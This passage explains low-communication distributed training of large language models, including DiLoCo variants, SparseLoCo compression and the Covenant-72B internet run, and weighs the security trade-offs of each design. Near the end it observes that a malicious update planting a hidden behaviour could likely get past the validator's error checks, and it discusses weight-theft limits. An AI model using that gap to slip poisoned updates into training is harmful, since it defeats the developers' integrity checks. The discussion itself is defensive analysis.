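Sending gradients at every step is only practical over fast links. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, ordinary data parallelism at internet speeds would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for many steps at a time:

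1. Every group starts with the same parameters and trains on its own data for H steps.
2. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is called the outer gradient.
3. The groups average their outer gradients.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the starting parameters, and every group continues from the result.

For M groups, with θ for the starting parameters and θ₁ to θ_M for the groups' new ones, the average is

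Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and two groups change it to 8 and 9. The differences are 2 and 1, so their average, Δ, is 1.5. Subtracting Δ from 10 gives 8.5, the plain average of 8 and 9. DiLoCo's second optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. If those updates lowered the parameter, it ends up below 8.5. Douillard, Rush and colleagues write that momentum gives a much better model than plain averaging.

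In the earlier example, eight workers training an 8-billion-parameter model each send 28 GB per step. If each worker becomes a group and they synchronise every 500 steps, the average falls to

28 GB / 500 = 56 MB per step.

The groups still send all 28 GB at once when they synchronise. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The figures in the table are calculated for ten-second steps and a model divided into 25 fragments, with a different fragment synchronised every 20 steps.

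| Method | Average per step | Average speed needed | Data in one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 28 GB | 22.4 Gb/s | 28 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 56 MB | 45 Mb/s | 28 GB |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 500 steps for each fragment | 56 MB | 45 Mb/s | 1.12 GB |

Groups can keep training while they send a fragment of the model. If the transfer can take two training steps, a fragment needs a link of only 0.45 Gb/s, compared with 11.2 Gb/s for the whole model.

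At these speeds, performance no longer justifies kernel bypass or GPUDirect RDMA between groups. One CPU core that encrypts 4 GB/s would need seven seconds to encrypt 28 GB, once every 83 minutes. The data can pass through main memory and the kernel's ordinary network code, where an operator can filter and log it, so the link doesn't need RDMA.

### Groups that no longer wait for each other

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, one slow or broken group holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, puts a central program called the syncer between the groups. Each group reports its progress and continues training. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the groups that are ready and combines the versions, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. It then sends back the result.

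The syncer can proceed with only one group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. In a test on two generations of TPU, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the syncer never waited, and recovered to 37.0 with the wait.

Two features of this design help security. After each step, the system copies the updated model to the main memory of the TPUs' host machines and sends fragments from there, so the network between groups never needs access to the TPUs' memory. The syncer runs on ordinary CPUs and does simple arithmetic, so its core code could be short enough to review thoroughly. But the syncer also holds the complete model, which makes it worth attacking.

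Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared training in eight decoupled groups with ordinary data parallelism. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in decoupled groups on one trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips after a failure.

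*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a training run of a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation over the same distance. In simulations with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 Gb/s.

### The largest runs and their quality

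In the largest long run, described in *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone with such hardware could join. Every 30 steps, participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage and downloaded the others' updates.

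The training method, SparseLoCo, has each participant compress its update by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. The participant keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next update.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation, which is hard to reconcile with their stated limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, not counting the time to download other participants' updates. Perhaps the limits apply to each GPU, or part of the transfer overlaps with computation.

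They compared the model with two others of similar size that developers had trained in ordinary data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a situation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
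| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this performance is far below that of the best models of 2026. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports an MMLU score of only 61.1 for the same project's 72-billion-parameter model after about one trillion tokens. The later gain may come from a short final phase on better data. Still, a model this large can clearly learn well from infrequent, compressed updates.

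Infrequent updates also leave time to check them. In the Covenant run, a validator program measured the model's error on small samples of data before and after applying a participant's update, and chose which updates to use. To catch copying, it also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. The system scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate. A company could use similar checks against a compromised group, though it could hardly run them at every step of ordinary training. An update that gave the model a hidden behaviour without raising its error on the samples would probably still pass.

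### What remains inside each group

Training large models still requires fast communication within each group of chips. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group runs an ordinary data-parallel job on a share of the chips. Each Covenant participant used sharded data parallelism across its own GPUs.

A Covenant participant with eight GPUs, however, needed only one server. GPUs in one server can exchange data over NVLink, so they do not need RDMA, although they still need a collective library and the GPU driver. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink to 72 GPUs, which have about 13 TB of memory in total. If training takes about 8 bytes per parameter, as in the earlier figure for Llama 3.1, one such rack could hold a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters. In principle, even a very large model might not need an RDMA network within each participant's group of GPUs.

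The difficulty is the number of groups: a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,390 groups of 72, whereas the Covenant run had at most 20 participants and Google's quality tests used at most 16 groups. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can beat ordinary data parallelism when there are few groups, but that for the same total computation, its quality falls with more groups or more steps between exchanges. Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that their method compares better as models grow, which may offset some of this loss. On present evidence, a company with 100,000 GPUs would be safer choosing eight groups of 12,500, and each group would need the full communication stack.

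Some developers split a single copy of the model over slow links instead. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model divided into 16 pipeline stages, each on a single A100 GPU reached over the internet. Compression reduced the activations passed between stages from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, and the system trained at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At the run's 9,000 tokens per second, training on as many tokens as Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion, would take almost four years, though more copies of the pipeline would shorten that. The run shows that the data can move fast enough, but it was too short to show whether such heavy compression harms a fully trained model.

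Other evidence on split models is similarly limited. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over the internet. The company 0G reports that a method called DiLoCoX trained a 107-billion-parameter model 357 times as fast as all-reduce over a simulated 1 Gb/s link. The model's loss, a measure of its error, was 7.7% higher, and the test lasted only 4,000 steps on a small collection of text.

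Rare synchronisation also does little to keep the weights secret. Each DiLoCo group holds the complete model, so an intruder needs to break into only one, and more sites mean more places to guard. The exchanges are too large for the kind of limits on outbound data that the draft SL5 standard describes. SparseLoCo's compressed update takes about 0.22 bits per parameter, which makes it one eighteenth the size of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. If the limit is low enough that stealing the compressed model takes two years, sending a single update takes 40 days.

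The draft suggests carrying updates on drives once a day, which avoids the limit but leaves 8,640 steps between exchanges. Cruz considers DiLoCo well established for intervals of up to 500 steps.
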